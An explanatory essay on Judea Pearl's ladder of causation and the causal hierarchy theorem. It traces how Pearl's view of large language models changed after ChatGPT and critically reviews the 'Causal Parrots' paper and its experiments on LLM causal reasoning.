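# Judea Pearl on large language models and causal reasoning

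## The ladder of causation and Pearl's view of machine learning before ChatGPT

Judea Pearl, born in Tel Aviv in 1936, is a computer scientist and statistician who has been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles since 1970. He won the 2011 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for mathematical methods that let machines reason about probabilities and causes.

Pearl holds that questions about cause and effect fall into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder, and that evidence sufficient for a lower rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one. In 2018 he concluded that machine learning was stuck on the lowest rung. People could later ask ChatGPT and other large language models (LLMs) what would have happened if things had gone differently, and often got a sensible reply. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict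 the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Pearl has since revised his position, arguing that that text already contains causal knowledge. His revision is hard to understand without his earlier view and the mathematics behind it.

### The three rungs

Pearl explains the ladder with smoking in a podcast interview, The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*.

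The first rung is association. A researcher observes which patients smoke and which have cancer, without interfering. Anyone with enough records can work out by counting how many more years a man who smokes heavily will probably live. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people observed to have x.

Rung two is intervention. Suppose somebody forces you to smoke five packs a day, starting tomorrow. How long will you live? Records of existing smokers may give the wrong answer, because people who take up smoking may already differ from other people in their work, income or health, and any of those differences could shorten a life. Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value, so the question is about P(y | do(x)). An experiment could answer it, though this one would be unethical.

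Rung three is for counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. Pearl imagines being an alert 80-year-old who smokes five packs a day, and asks whether he would be as alert had he never smoked. This is harder than a rung-two question because we already know how he turned out. Reaching 80 in good shape on five packs a day is evidence about his metabolism, and an average over a whole population leaves that evidence out. The notation P(y_x | x′, y′) means the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. Experiments don't supply this probability directly because, as Pearl explains in his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, nobody can take people who have had a drug and re-run the trial on them without it.

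A model that can answer questions on a higher rung of the ladder can also answer those on lower rungs, but moving up is difficult. For example, someone with a model good enough for counterfactuals can also use it for interventions, since "what will happen if we double the price?" is closely related to "what would happen had the price been twice what it is?"

### Equations, interventions and graphs

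Ordinary algebra can't express that one thing causes another. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl gives the example of a barometer that falls because a storm is coming. An equation relating the two can be read in either direction, but changing the barometer reading doesn't change the weather. Pearl's solution was to borrow the assignment statement from programming, where "set Y to the value of X" can't be reversed.

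A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of such assignments, saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the formal version. It has a set of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model with some probability distribution; a set of observed variables V; and, for each observed variable, a function

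v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes within the model and u_i for the background variables that affect it.

All three rungs follow from this one model. For rung one, we run the equations for every possible setting of the background variables and add up the probabilities. For rung two, we replace only the equation for X with the constant x and run the equations again. The notation do(x) means this replacement. For rung three, the counterfactual, we first use what actually happened to work out which background settings are still possible, then replace the equation and run the altered model on those settings only.

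A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph of an SCM, an arrow runs from every observed variable on the right-hand side of each equation to the variable on the left. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not the exact form of the functions. People can often draw the graph even when they can't write the equations.

### Four models with coins

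In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X. In model B, X and Y both copy a hidden fair coin. Both models produce two heads half the time and two tails the other half, so you can't tell them apart by observing more rounds.

If we intervene to set X to heads, Y still copies X in model A, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1. In model B, Y depends only on the hidden coin, so this probability is 1/2.

One round of experiments would distinguish model A from model B, but experiments can't distinguish every pair of models. In model C, X and Y are independent fair coins, each recorded as 0 or 1. In model D, X is a fair coin and Y = X XOR U, where U is a hidden fair coin, so Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. In both models, an observer sees each of the four combinations of X and Y a quarter of the time. An experimenter who fixes X at either value finds that Y is still 1 half the time, and one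 who fixes Y finds the same about X. No amount of observing or experimenting on X and Y can therefore distinguish C from D.

The two models disagree about what Y would have been if X had been 0 in a round where both X and Y were 1. In model C, Y would certainly still be 1, because Y's own coin landed heads and X had no effect on it. In model D, Y would certainly be 0. When X=1, Y can only be 1 if the hidden coin U is 0, and with U still at 0, changing X to 0 makes Y 0.

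Bareinboim and colleagues use an almost identical pair of models, with X as a treatment and Y as recovery. In one model, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway, while in the other the patient would have lived without it. A perfect trial would show no average effect under either model, so it couldn't settle whether the treatment was to blame.

Moving from one rung to another can also reverse a practical conclusion. In another of their invented examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms those who don't. Doctors give it mostly to people with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients develop high blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. This makes the drug look excellent, but if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared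 with 40% if nobody got it. On the counterfactual rung, only about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived with it. The doctors had therefore been choosing well, which neither the survival records nor a trial of the drug on everyone would have shown by itself.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples illustrate a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher rung without assumptions from that higher rung.

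"Almost never" means that if an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs, the probability that a lower rung determines everything on a higher rung is zero. Exceptions are still possible, and model A is one. Since Y always equals whatever X is set to, no hidden factor can change the outcome, so experiments and observations together determine all the counterfactuals. A lamp wired to a switch is close to model A, so exceptions of this kind can be ordinary. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every SCM there is another that produces the same observations but different experimental results.

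The coin examples illustrate the theorem but don't prove it. They use two pairs of models to show that a lower rung can fail to determine a higher one, whereas the theorem covers nearly every SCM. For the step from experiments to counterfactuals, the proof uses a general method for altering a model very slightly so that some counterfactual changes but the results of every observation and experiment stay the same.

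The part about added assumptions matters just as much, because without it the theorem would seem to rule out most of epidemiology. In the case of models A and B, if you know that nothing hidden affects both X and Y, and that any influence runs from X to Y, then seeing and doing coincide and observation gives the right answer, but that knowledge didn't come from observation. Researchers can also often recover parts of a causal graph from observational data by making more general assumptions, such as that independences in the data reflect the causal structure and not effects that happen to cancel out. *Judea Pearl* (Wasserstein, 2018) records Pearl informally telling statisticians much the same thing, that causal conclusions require causal assumptions or experiments.

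Pearl does not insist that assumptions come from data. In the podcast interview, he says he needs no data to believe that the rooster's crowing has no effect on the sun. He is willing to assert this and defend it if somebody objects. But scale cannot replace an assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues state that no amount of computing time, memory or data gets a system from one rung to the next if it can represent only lower-rung questions. Pearl thought this was bad news for machine learning.

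### Stuck on rung one

Pearl made that case to a general audience in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie. Mackenzie (2023) summarizes the book's position in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Pearl: machine learning had not got past the first rung, and computers could not correctly answer questions about interventions, let alone counterfactuals.

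The interviews and articles around the book are blunter. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that deep learning was stuck at the level of associations and that all its achievements amounted to fitting a curve to data. He said it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are not enough to answer questions about interventions. He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He asked what would come next, and whether a robot scientist could plan an experiment and find something new.

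In the *Wall Street Journal* that same month, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) described a hypothetical drugstore pricing program called Charlie. Charlie finds in the store's records that past changes in the price of toothpaste had no effect on how much the store sold, so it recommends a higher price. Sales of toothpaste then drop, along with sales of dental floss and cookies. The human manager had only ever changed the price when competitors changed theirs, but this time the store raised it alone. Charlie used rung-one data, the record of past prices and sales, to answer a rung-two question about what would happen if the store raised the price itself. More records of the same kind would only have increased its confidence in the wrong answer.

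Pearl thought machines needed causal models. He expected that people would first program these models by hand, perhaps within ten years, and that machines would later propose their own models and correct them against evidence. Pearl (2018) described seven tasks that he considered out of reach for systems that learn only associations. Researchers had already accomplished all seven with causal models.

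The mathematics supports the claim that a system with only observations and no causal assumptions cannot in general answer rung-two questions, and the theorem later made this precise. The claim that existing machine learning fitted that description is empirical and less clear-cut. In the newspaper column, Pearl himself allowed an exception for closed domains with inviolable rules, such as chess, where programs could reach the higher rungs. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, on rung two of their table. "Stuck on rung one" was therefore a fair description of a program that labels photographs, but a less accurate description of a program that acts.

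Pearl is also credited with a harsher remark from these years, that foundation models are "castles in the air". Foundation models are large models, such as LLMs, that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) attribute the remark to Pearl "via social media", without a date, and say the question of whether he was right helped prompt their paper. The attribution is probably a mistake. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) attribute the same words to Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, who spoke them at a Stanford workshop on 23–24 August 2021. Malik confirms the phrase in his *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021). No post by Pearl with that wording has come to light.

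Malik's complaint was also different. He thought language models lacked grounding because they had never perceived or acted in a physical world. Pearl's own post, which Marcus and Davis quoted in October 2021, was about the Stanford announcement that August. He asked by what scientific principle foundation models could "circumvent the theoretical limitations of data-centric methods as we know them". This was again his argument from the ladder, and he kept to it in a talk at UCLA on 27 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. In that talk, *What Is Causal Inference*, Pearl (2022) contrasted a data-centric paradigm, concerned with how best to fit the data, with a scientific one that starts from the question of what the world must be like before the data can answer a question.

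## Pearl's explanation since ChatGPT: causal knowledge taken from human text

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Five weeks later, Pearl reviewed the year in a blog post, *Causal Inference (CI)* (2023), that did not mention ChatGPT. He noted that people were asking whether deep learning could ever acquire causal abilities, and said he had already answered "in the negative".

By September 2023 Pearl had a new explanation. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed him, and that he had to reconsider his "proof" that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He hadn't considered that the training text might contain causal information, which a program could cite without access to the underlying data.

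### The argument

Pearl has made this argument mostly in conversation. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Rung-one data can't answer questions on the higher rungs unaided.
2. People who already have causal models write the text that LLMs train on, and they state their causal conclusions in it.
3. So correct causal answers from an LLM don't refute the ladder.
4. The LLM copies or blends those people's models and has none of its own.

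The opening premise restates the causal hierarchy theorem in plain words. The coin models show why text makes a difference. You can't tell model A, where Y copies X, from model B, where both copy a hidden coin, just by watching. But if somebody who knows the machine writes "changing X does nothing to Y", you know that it's B. That sentence answers a rung-two question for readers who haven't done an experiment.

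Medical writing is full of such sentences. Pearl used hospitals as his example in an interview with Harris (2026), *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. He said that developers feed an LLM interpretations by doctors who already have a model of the disease, rather than the raw records of treatments and outcomes.

The philosopher Justin Tiehen makes much the same point as an objection to Pearl's older view. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, he argues that words about causes are observable even though causes themselves may not be. The word "cause" appears in ChatGPT's training data just as the word "red" does. A system that learns only associations can therefore learn which counterfactual sentences tend to go with a description of a firing squad. Pearl has conceded in his account since 2023 that the theorem doesn't rule this out, because the associations are among words and not among the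 events they describe.

Pearl's two premises imply that LLMs don't refute the ladder, but not that an LLM has no causal model of its own, because the source of information doesn't determine how a learner represents it. Two students can read the same physics textbook, and one memorises the worked examples while the other learns the equations. Pearl needs separate evidence that LLMs are like the student who memorises. In April 2024 he told Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, that he had no idea how an LLM mixes the models it copies. On The Peterman Pod he called the process a mystery that nobody had yet decoded. If nobody understands the process, it's hard to be confident that it produces no causal model.

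People also learn causes from books, and Pearl told Mackenzie that the new kind of AI resembled learning from teachers who can't experiment and who got their own knowledge from books. Humans are still different, he said, because we are born with a causal template that we keep updating. In a December 2020 blog post, he had credited such templates with letting toddlers quickly make sense of their toys, writing that it is hard to find a needle in a haystack and much harder if you have never seen a needle.

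This reply rightly focuses on what the learner has before reading the book. But it doesn't show that training on a vast amount of text fails to produce something that serves the same function as the template.

### Did Pearl retract his earlier view?

Pearl's wording has changed more than his reasoning. In September 2023 he told Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because the data is now text, which may contain information from rungs two and three. In April 2024 he told Molak that LLMs aren't "constrained by the ladder". He said they copy people's causal models and, when no copied model matches the question, combine several into a "salad of associations".

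In December 2024, Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI* quoted Pearl as saying that LLMs train on texts by authors "who already have causal models of the world". In January 2026 he told Harris that LLMs summarise such models and that there are mathematical limits that scaling up can't cross. In an undated episode of The Peterman Pod, he said that LLMs "do not violate" the ladder's restriction. Pearl also posts on X, but no post since ChatGPT that makes this argument has been found with both its wording and its date.

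Pearl's phrases "do not hold anymore" and "do not violate" seem contradictory, but he gives the same reason for both, which is that the text contains higher-rung information. He is using "restriction" in two senses. LLMs have broken the restriction that a program can't learn to answer rung-two questions from passively collected data, but not the restriction that a rung-two answer requires rung-two information from some source. The theorem concerns only what information an answer requires, so ChatGPT gave Pearl no reason to reconsider the mathematics.

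Pearl did have to give up a forecast, and in that sense the 2023 interview is a partial retraction. The forecast was conditional. In a passage from *The Book of Why* that Tiehen quotes, Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that deep-learning systems would never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. Pearl wrongly assumed that this condition would remain true of the systems people built.

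Wu and Yu (2025) go further in a Chinese paper, *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*. They hold that GPT-4 thoroughly disproved Pearl's critique of AI, and they take the 2023 interview as his admission that he had been wrong about the ladder. They argue that ChatGPT answers questions from all three rungs even though every stage of its training teaches it correlations between pieces of text, which are rung-one knowledge. They say Pearl was thinking of causal reasoning from data and overlooked causal reasoning from knowledge.

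Pearl now cites the same fact, that the training text contains human causal knowledge, in his own defence. The training data is on rung one if treated as statistics about words, but much of it is on a higher rung if treated as statements about the world. Either way, GPT-4 refutes the forecast but not the theorem. Wu and Yu distinguish displaying a causal ability from having one, and they don't credit GPT-4 with understanding causes. They do leave open the more radical possibility that causal inference is just very abstract pattern recognition.

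I think the weakest part of Pearl's current position is the claim about scaling.

Pearl told Molak that the kind of data matters, but not the size. However, scaling up an LLM usually means adding text, which by Pearl's account contains information from the higher rungs. Some of that text describes experiments, and Molak mentioned work by Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind, who argues that models can learn strategies for experimenting from such passive data. So the theorem limits what an LLM could discover from records that nobody has interpreted, but not how many causal questions a larger LLM could answer.

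### The firing squad

Pearl tests LLMs with a story that he and Mackenzie use in *The Book of Why* to explain the ladder of causation. A court orders an execution. The captain then signals two soldiers, A and B, who fire only on his signal and never miss. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner, who is now dead. Pearl asks whether the prisoner would be alive if soldier A had not fired.

Let U be the court's order, C the captain's signal, A and B the two soldiers' shots, and D the prisoner's death, each either 1 (it happens) or 0 (it doesn't). The structural causal model is:

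C ← U
A ← C
B ← C
D ← A or B

To answer the question, we first infer from the prisoner's death that at least one soldier fired, which means that the captain signalled and the court gave the order. We then replace the equation for A with A = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. The court's order still stands, so the captain still signals, B still fires, and the prisoner still dies.

The probability that the prisoner dies if soldier A doesn't fire is different on each of the three rungs. Suppose the court orders an execution in half of all cases. If you only see that A hasn't fired, the probability of death is 0, because that means there was no signal. If you take away A's rifle before the court decides, the probability is 1/2, because B will still fire whenever the order comes. If you know that the prisoner died, the probability that he would have died without A's shot is 1.

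Pearl told Molak that he prefers this puzzle to large benchmarks because it has four variables and he knows the right answer. With a subject like COVID-19, he said, there is no ground truth to check against.

According to Pearl's account to Mackenzie, ChatGPT first digressed into topics such as the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner could still have died, assuming that soldier 2 received the signal and acted on it. Pearl finally got what he called an A+ answer: the prisoner would still be dead, because soldier 2 would have fired on the captain's signal. ChatGPT also used the philosophers' term "overdetermination" for an effect with more than one sufficient cause.

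Pearl was less generous later. He complained to Molak that he had to keep restating assumptions anyone could work out from the story, and in causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI* he called the final response a "cookbook answer" from philosophy papers.

Pearl may well be right about that, but the episode can't show it. ChatGPT's final explanation follows the causal chain correctly, but a program could produce it either by tracing the story or by recalling a published discussion of a famous puzzle. His prompts may also have supplied much of the answer. We can infer little about later models from how much coaxing ChatGPT needed in 2023.

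Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no structure into which it can fit new knowledge, so you would have to prompt it again from scratch if you gave it a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad. This claim is testable. Pearl didn't spell out the inoculation problem, but it could go like this. A health office orders a vaccination, a clinic passes the order to two nurses, each nurse gives a dose, and either dose is enough to protect the patient. Would the patient be protected if the first nurse had stayed at home? The equations are the same as in the firing squad problem. A model that has learned the structure should do equally well on both problems, while a model that has learned only the famous story should do worse on the one about nurses.

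### Why a lookup table won't do

Pearl has long held that faking causal understanding amounts to having it. He disputes John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In response, Pearl asks how big the rulebook would have to be.

Three variables form three pairs, and in a causal graph each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 combinations. Two of them form cycles, which leaves 25 possible causal graphs. With four variables there are 543, and with five there are 29,281.

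Each graph also allows an enormous number of questions. In a model with ten yes-or-no variables, one can ask for the probability that a given variable is "yes" when each of the other nine is left out of the question, observed at either value, or set to either value. That gives 5⁹ questions, or nearly two million, about that variable and nearly 20 million about all ten, not counting counterfactuals. Ten equations, along with the probabilities of the background factors, would be enough to answer them all.

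A machine that reliably answers any causal question can't be looking up answers in a table. It must have something much more compact that generates them, and Pearl told causaLens that this is what a causal model is. That is why he thinks a machine that successfully faked causal reasoning would actually be doing it.

Pearl thinks LLMs get around the argument by copying. He said on The Peterman Pod that if you steal from other people on the internet, you don't need the computing resources that faking it without stealing would take. Those people have already done the reasoning, and the LLM only has to find and combine their results.

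But this explanation covers only answers that can be drawn from existing text. The internet is itself a finite table, and nobody has written down the answers to 20 million questions about an invented machine with ten switches. If an LLM could answer those reliably, Pearl's own argument would imply that it had a compact causal model, whatever text it was trained on. If it failed as soon as the questions became unfamiliar, that would support his charge of copying. The lookup-table argument therefore makes the question about the nurses more important than it first appears.

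### The raw-data test

Pearl and Mackenzie had earlier proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine is given a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old would. Pearl called passing it his life's work. Tiehen expects LLMs to pass eventually, and thinks this shows a fault in the test. He argues that an LLM could pass while depending entirely on people who can act and imagine and who write about it.

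On The Peterman Pod, Pearl proposed a harder task, in which the system would act as an automated scientist. It would get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer that no one had yet interpreted in causal terms, along with some experiments to run. He thinks today's LLMs can't do this without access to articles on the internet.

Without the experiments, the test would often be impossible for anyone. Pearl concedes that an LLM facing raw data would have the same difficulty as a physician. Even experiments leave some counterfactuals unresolved, so a fair test has to use questions that can be answered from the available data, experiments and assumptions.

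Disconnecting an LLM from the internet isn't enough to keep the articles away, because every LLM has already been trained on text saying that smoking causes cancer. A tester would need to use a new or invented phenomenon, or disguise the names of the variables. Failure would then be evidence that the system depends on other people's conclusions. Success would show that it can find causes, though it might still have learned the method from books, as human scientists do.

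Pearl's example of a successful learner is a baby in a crib who bangs toys together until it knows which ones make a noise. When the podcast's host suggested having a fleet of robots experiment at random and feed the results into an LLM, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing, but said he would still want to know how people do it. So he objects less to neural networks than to training them on conclusions that other people have already drawn.

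### Reinforcement learning and the hybrid

Mackenzie asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its own actions, gets a machine to rung two, and Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths". After many games of chess, he said, a program can tell that one move gives a better chance of checkmate than another, but it can't infer anything about a third move that it hasn't tried. It also can't combine what it knows about doing A and doing B to predict the result of doing both. Two drugs may each be safe alone but deadly together, and separate trials of each wouldn't reveal the danger. Pearl said that predicting the combined effect requires a causal model.

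Chess is an awkward example, because a program that has the rules can compute the consequences of moves it has never played, and Pearl had made an exception for chess in 2018. His point about combining actions is stronger. It also complicates his account of LLMs, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. An LLM that is trained on the results of its own actions has some rung-two data in addition to human text.

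Pearl's recommendation is to join the two methods. Causal calculus would work out which quantities a question requires, and machine learning would estimate them from data. He gave causaLens the example of the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is a set of factors, such as age and income, that account for the misleading part of the association between x and y. To apply the formula, you compare people who have the same z, then average the results, weighting each z by how common it is in the population. A causal graph shows which factors belong in z. Once z is chosen, everything on the right-hand side is a rung-one quantity, and a neural network can estimate it.

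In Communications of the ACM, Pearl described the two approaches as working in "symbiotic harmony". On The Peterman Pod, he called the combination causal AI and said he saw no impediment to its reaching human-level general intelligence. That prospect frightens him because he sees no way to guarantee that people could control the result.

The hybrid makes little use of the causal knowledge that Pearl says LLMs pick up from text. It uses the network only to estimate probabilities, and a person must supply the graph. Wu and Yu would have the LLM work on the graph too. They point out that drawing the graph is often the hardest part of a causal analysis because it depends on expert knowledge that no single researcher has in full. An LLM could propose graphs or look for gaps in one that a person has drawn, and researchers would then check the result using data and Pearl's formal methods.

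## The "causal parrots" hypothesis

Air gets colder as you climb a mountain. You could learn that altitude affects temperature, and not the reverse, by reading Wikipedia or by analyzing data. To learn it from data, you could record the altitude and temperature of many places. A standard method would then fit a line in each direction and check which one leaves errors unrelated to the supposed cause.

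In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues use this example to introduce a formal version of an idea close to Pearl's, that LLMs get causal facts from the written conclusions of people who studied the measurements. The training data for OPT, an LLM from Meta, included over six gigabytes of Wikipedia, for example. Text also contains false statements, which Zečević and colleagues think explains why LLMs get some causal questions right and others wrong. Their title adapts "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used in 2021 for language models that string together likely words without regard to meaning.

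"Causal Parrots" describes learning from text as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because text can contain the causal assumptions the theorem requires.

### Chocolate and Nobel prizes

Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person. Franz Messerli reported a correlation of 0.79 in 2012, with Switzerland at the top. The most likely explanation is that rich countries can afford both chocolate and research.

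The authors turn this into a model with three hidden fair coins, E1, E2 and E3, where E3 stands for national wealth. X is 1 if a country eats a lot of chocolate, and Y is 1 if it has many laureates:

X ← E3 AND E1
Y ← E3 AND E2

If you see that X is 1, you know that E3 came up 1, so Y depends only on E2 and P(Y=1 | X=1) is 1/2. If you set X to 1, say by handing out free chocolate, you learn nothing about E3. Both E2 and E3 still have to come up 1 for Y to be 1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1/4, the same as P(Y=1) among all countries.

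You can't determine from records of chocolate and prizes which of the two numbers to use for the free chocolate. A different model, in which chocolate does win prizes, could produce the same records, and there the answer would be 1/2. If you also read in a text that wealth affects both and that neither affects the other, you know to use 1/4.

*Causal Parrots* calls the source of such a text a meta SCM. One SCM is "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. In the paper's example, the meta SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the chocolate model, written as a grid of zeros and ones. Reading W is a rung-one observation, but it gives you a rung-two fact about chocolate.

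The graph, however, implies only that P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) equals P(Y=1). Finding that this value is 1/4 still requires counting the countries with many laureates. Strictly, then, W doesn't meet the paper's definition unless the text also gives that figure.

### The conjecture

"Causal Parrots" conjectures that an LLM answers a causal question correctly only when the causal fact was in its training data and was the answer that best met the training objective of minimising error in predicting text. The sentence "altitude causes temperature" and the question "does altitude cause temperature?" don't cause each other, but they tend to occur together because both stem from the same physical fact. An LLM could learn that correlation without representing anything about air.

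Proving the hypothesis would require identifying the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that LLMs give those answers. "Causal Parrots" concedes that the first two steps are "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", so it tests only whether LLMs give the right answers.

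Correct answers can't show whether an LLM is repeating causal facts from text or has built a causal model out of that text, because it could give them either way. Zečević conceded a similar point in Causal Bandits Podcast's *Causality, LLMs & Abstractions* (2023). He said you can't use an exam to distinguish someone who learned a fact by doing the experiment from someone who learned it from the experimenter's book. An examiner would need questions that no book answers to tell them apart.

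### What the LLMs got right

"Causal Parrots" tested GPT-3, OPT and Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha), and later added GPT-4. All four models are long out of date, so their scores now matter only for what they imply about the hypothesis.

| Model | Causal chains (20 questions) | Intuitive physics (36) | Chains in words (15) | Of these, invented words (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45% | 61% | 5 right | 0 right |
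| Luminous | 50% | 11% | 7 right | 3 right |
| OPT | 20% | 19% | 4 right | 0 right |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 92% | 13 right | 6 right |

A typical causal-chain question was "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" The longest chains had ten links, and some questions shuffled the order or asked about only part of the chain. The three older models scored below the 75% that a program would have got by always answering yes. When the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all 20 questions right, but the researchers note that it may simply have been imitating the method in the examples.

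The marking was sometimes harsh. When asked about the shortest chain, GPT-3 answered that A might cause C but that the two might also be unrelated. The authors marked this wrong because they define a cause as anything connected to its effect by a path of arrows. On a counterfactual definition, GPT-3's answer was defensible. For example, rain makes you take the bus and the bus gets you to work, but if you would have walked there on a dry day, the rain didn't cause you to get to work.

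The physics questions covered things like balls rolling off tables. GPT-3 wrongly answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. It answered correctly when the prompt called the wrong answer "what most people say" and continued "but in reality". The hint contains no physics, but writers often use it to signal a trick question, so GPT-3 seems to have responded to a pattern in text.

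The questions about invented words are the hardest for the hypothesis to explain. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains built from the nonsense words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". Six is a small number, but someone guessing yes or no would get them all right only one time in 64. GPT-4 can't have recalled facts about these things, because they don't exist. Its two mistakes in this set were both on chains that included real things, such as melting poles, so outside knowledge seems to have misled it, which is also the paper's explanation.

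The authors suggest that GPT-4 may have seen their questions before. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper with some of the same experiments, came out before GPT-4, and OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the questions they had sent to its models. They admit they can't prove this. They apply this warning to the chain and physics scores, but not to those for the invented words.

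Someone could rescue the conjecture by counting the rule "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" as one of the causal facts in the training data. But "parrot" would then be the wrong word, because applying a general rule to words that nobody has used before is what people ordinarily call reasoning.

### Recovering known causal graphs

Another experiment required the LLMs only to recall facts. It used six small causal graphs with accepted answers, on altitude, health, driving, recovery from illness, cancer and earthquakes. The LLMs were asked about every pair of variables in both directions, using five wordings such as "Does X cause Y?", for a total of 330 questions. The prompts gave the variables' names but no measurements.

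The results were poor. On the cancer graph, GPT-3 averaged 7.0 wrong arrows and GPT-4 averaged 7.4, counting missing, extra and backwards arrows. The true graph has only four arrows, so a program that answered no to everything would have had four wrong. Changing the wording could also change GPT-3's graph considerably. The authors conclude that LLMs are at best weak parrots, since they fail to reproduce much of what their training text contains.

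The scoring is partly to blame for the poor results. Three of the five wordings asked only whether two things were causally related, and for altitude and temperature the right answer is yes in either order. The scoring treated the two yeses as an error because the true graph has an arrow in only one direction. A model that answered all ten questions about this pair correctly would get exactly the scores Luminous got, with three of its five graphs marked wrong. GPT-3 found the arrow with only one wording, even though the paper uses this very fact to show what an LLM can pick up from Wikipedia.

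The researchers then built a program that was closer to a real parrot. They took 16,567 pairs of causes and effects from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They wrote each pair as a sentence in five ways, then did the same with cause and effect swapped. An OpenAI model turned all 165,670 sentences into lists of numbers that put similar meanings close together. To decide whether smoking causes cancer, the program found the nearest stored sentence and answered yes if it came from a true pair and no if it came from a swapped one.

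This worked for smoking and cancer with all five wordings, and for driving style and fuel with four. Compared with asking GPT-3 directly, it reduced the average number of wrong arrows from 7.0 to 5.8 on the cancer graph and from 2.6 to 2.0 on the driving graph. On the earthquake graph, where the authors couldn't confirm that ConceptNet had the relevant facts, the average rose from 4.6 to 11.4.

*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024) treats the improvement as support for the idea that LLMs recall causal links. But the experiment shows only that looking up stored facts can produce right answers, which nobody doubted. In nearly every case, the LLMs also gave more one-way answers to "does X cause Y?" than to "are X and Y causally related?", as they should, while the lookup program mostly didn't.

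### Three claims in one word

Calling an LLM a causal parrot can mean that its causal knowledge came from text, that it only retrieves this knowledge, or that it can't be causal at all. These claims need different evidence, and Pearl doesn't accept all of them.

Pearl fully agrees that LLMs' causal knowledge came from text. Few people dispute this, and it's nearly true by definition for a model trained only on text. He told Mackenzie that a deep-learning system trained on data from actual firing squads, and not on writing about causes, couldn't even understand his question about the riflemen. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on training LLMs to choose experiments, explains that the patterns in scientific writing track real causes because the writers understand those causes. LLMs seem to pick up people's mistakes as well. Willig (2025), in *Beyond Causal Parrots*, describes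 a study he worked on in which three LLMs had the same bias as people, judging a cause to be stronger when it was the middle link of a chain than when it was the common cause of two effects.

Pearl only partly agrees that LLMs merely retrieve answers from their training data. The "salad" of copied models that he described to Molak could give an answer that nobody wrote down. GPT-4's success with invented words also counts against pure retrieval. A better test would use questions whose answers can't be retrieved. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) starts from the parrot finding and tests whether LLMs can infer causes from stated correlations alone.

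Pearl said in 2023 that ChatGPT had no causal model, which is a narrower claim than that an LLM can't be causal. In 2024 he spoke at the workshop "Are Large Language Models Simply Causal Parrots?", which Zečević, Dhami, Molak and others organised. According to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2* (2024), he discussed whether LLMs might learn "a partial implicit world model". Some participants were convinced that LLMs are parrots, while others thought it was too early to say.

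### Can an LLM be causal?

Zečević and colleagues give three reasons why LLMs can't be causal. The models train on text rather than physical measurements, they contain no explicit causal assumptions such as structural equations, and, by the causal hierarchy theorem, causal inference is impossible from purely observational data.

None of these reasons is enough to show that LLMs are not causal. Training on text explains where the knowledge came from, but not what form it takes inside the model. A network could represent causal assumptions without anyone having labelled them, as a brain presumably does. The appeal to the theorem also conflicts with an exception in "Causal Parrots" itself, which counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right rung-two fact, wherever the fact came from. By that standard, an LLM is causal for every question about interventions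 that it gets right.

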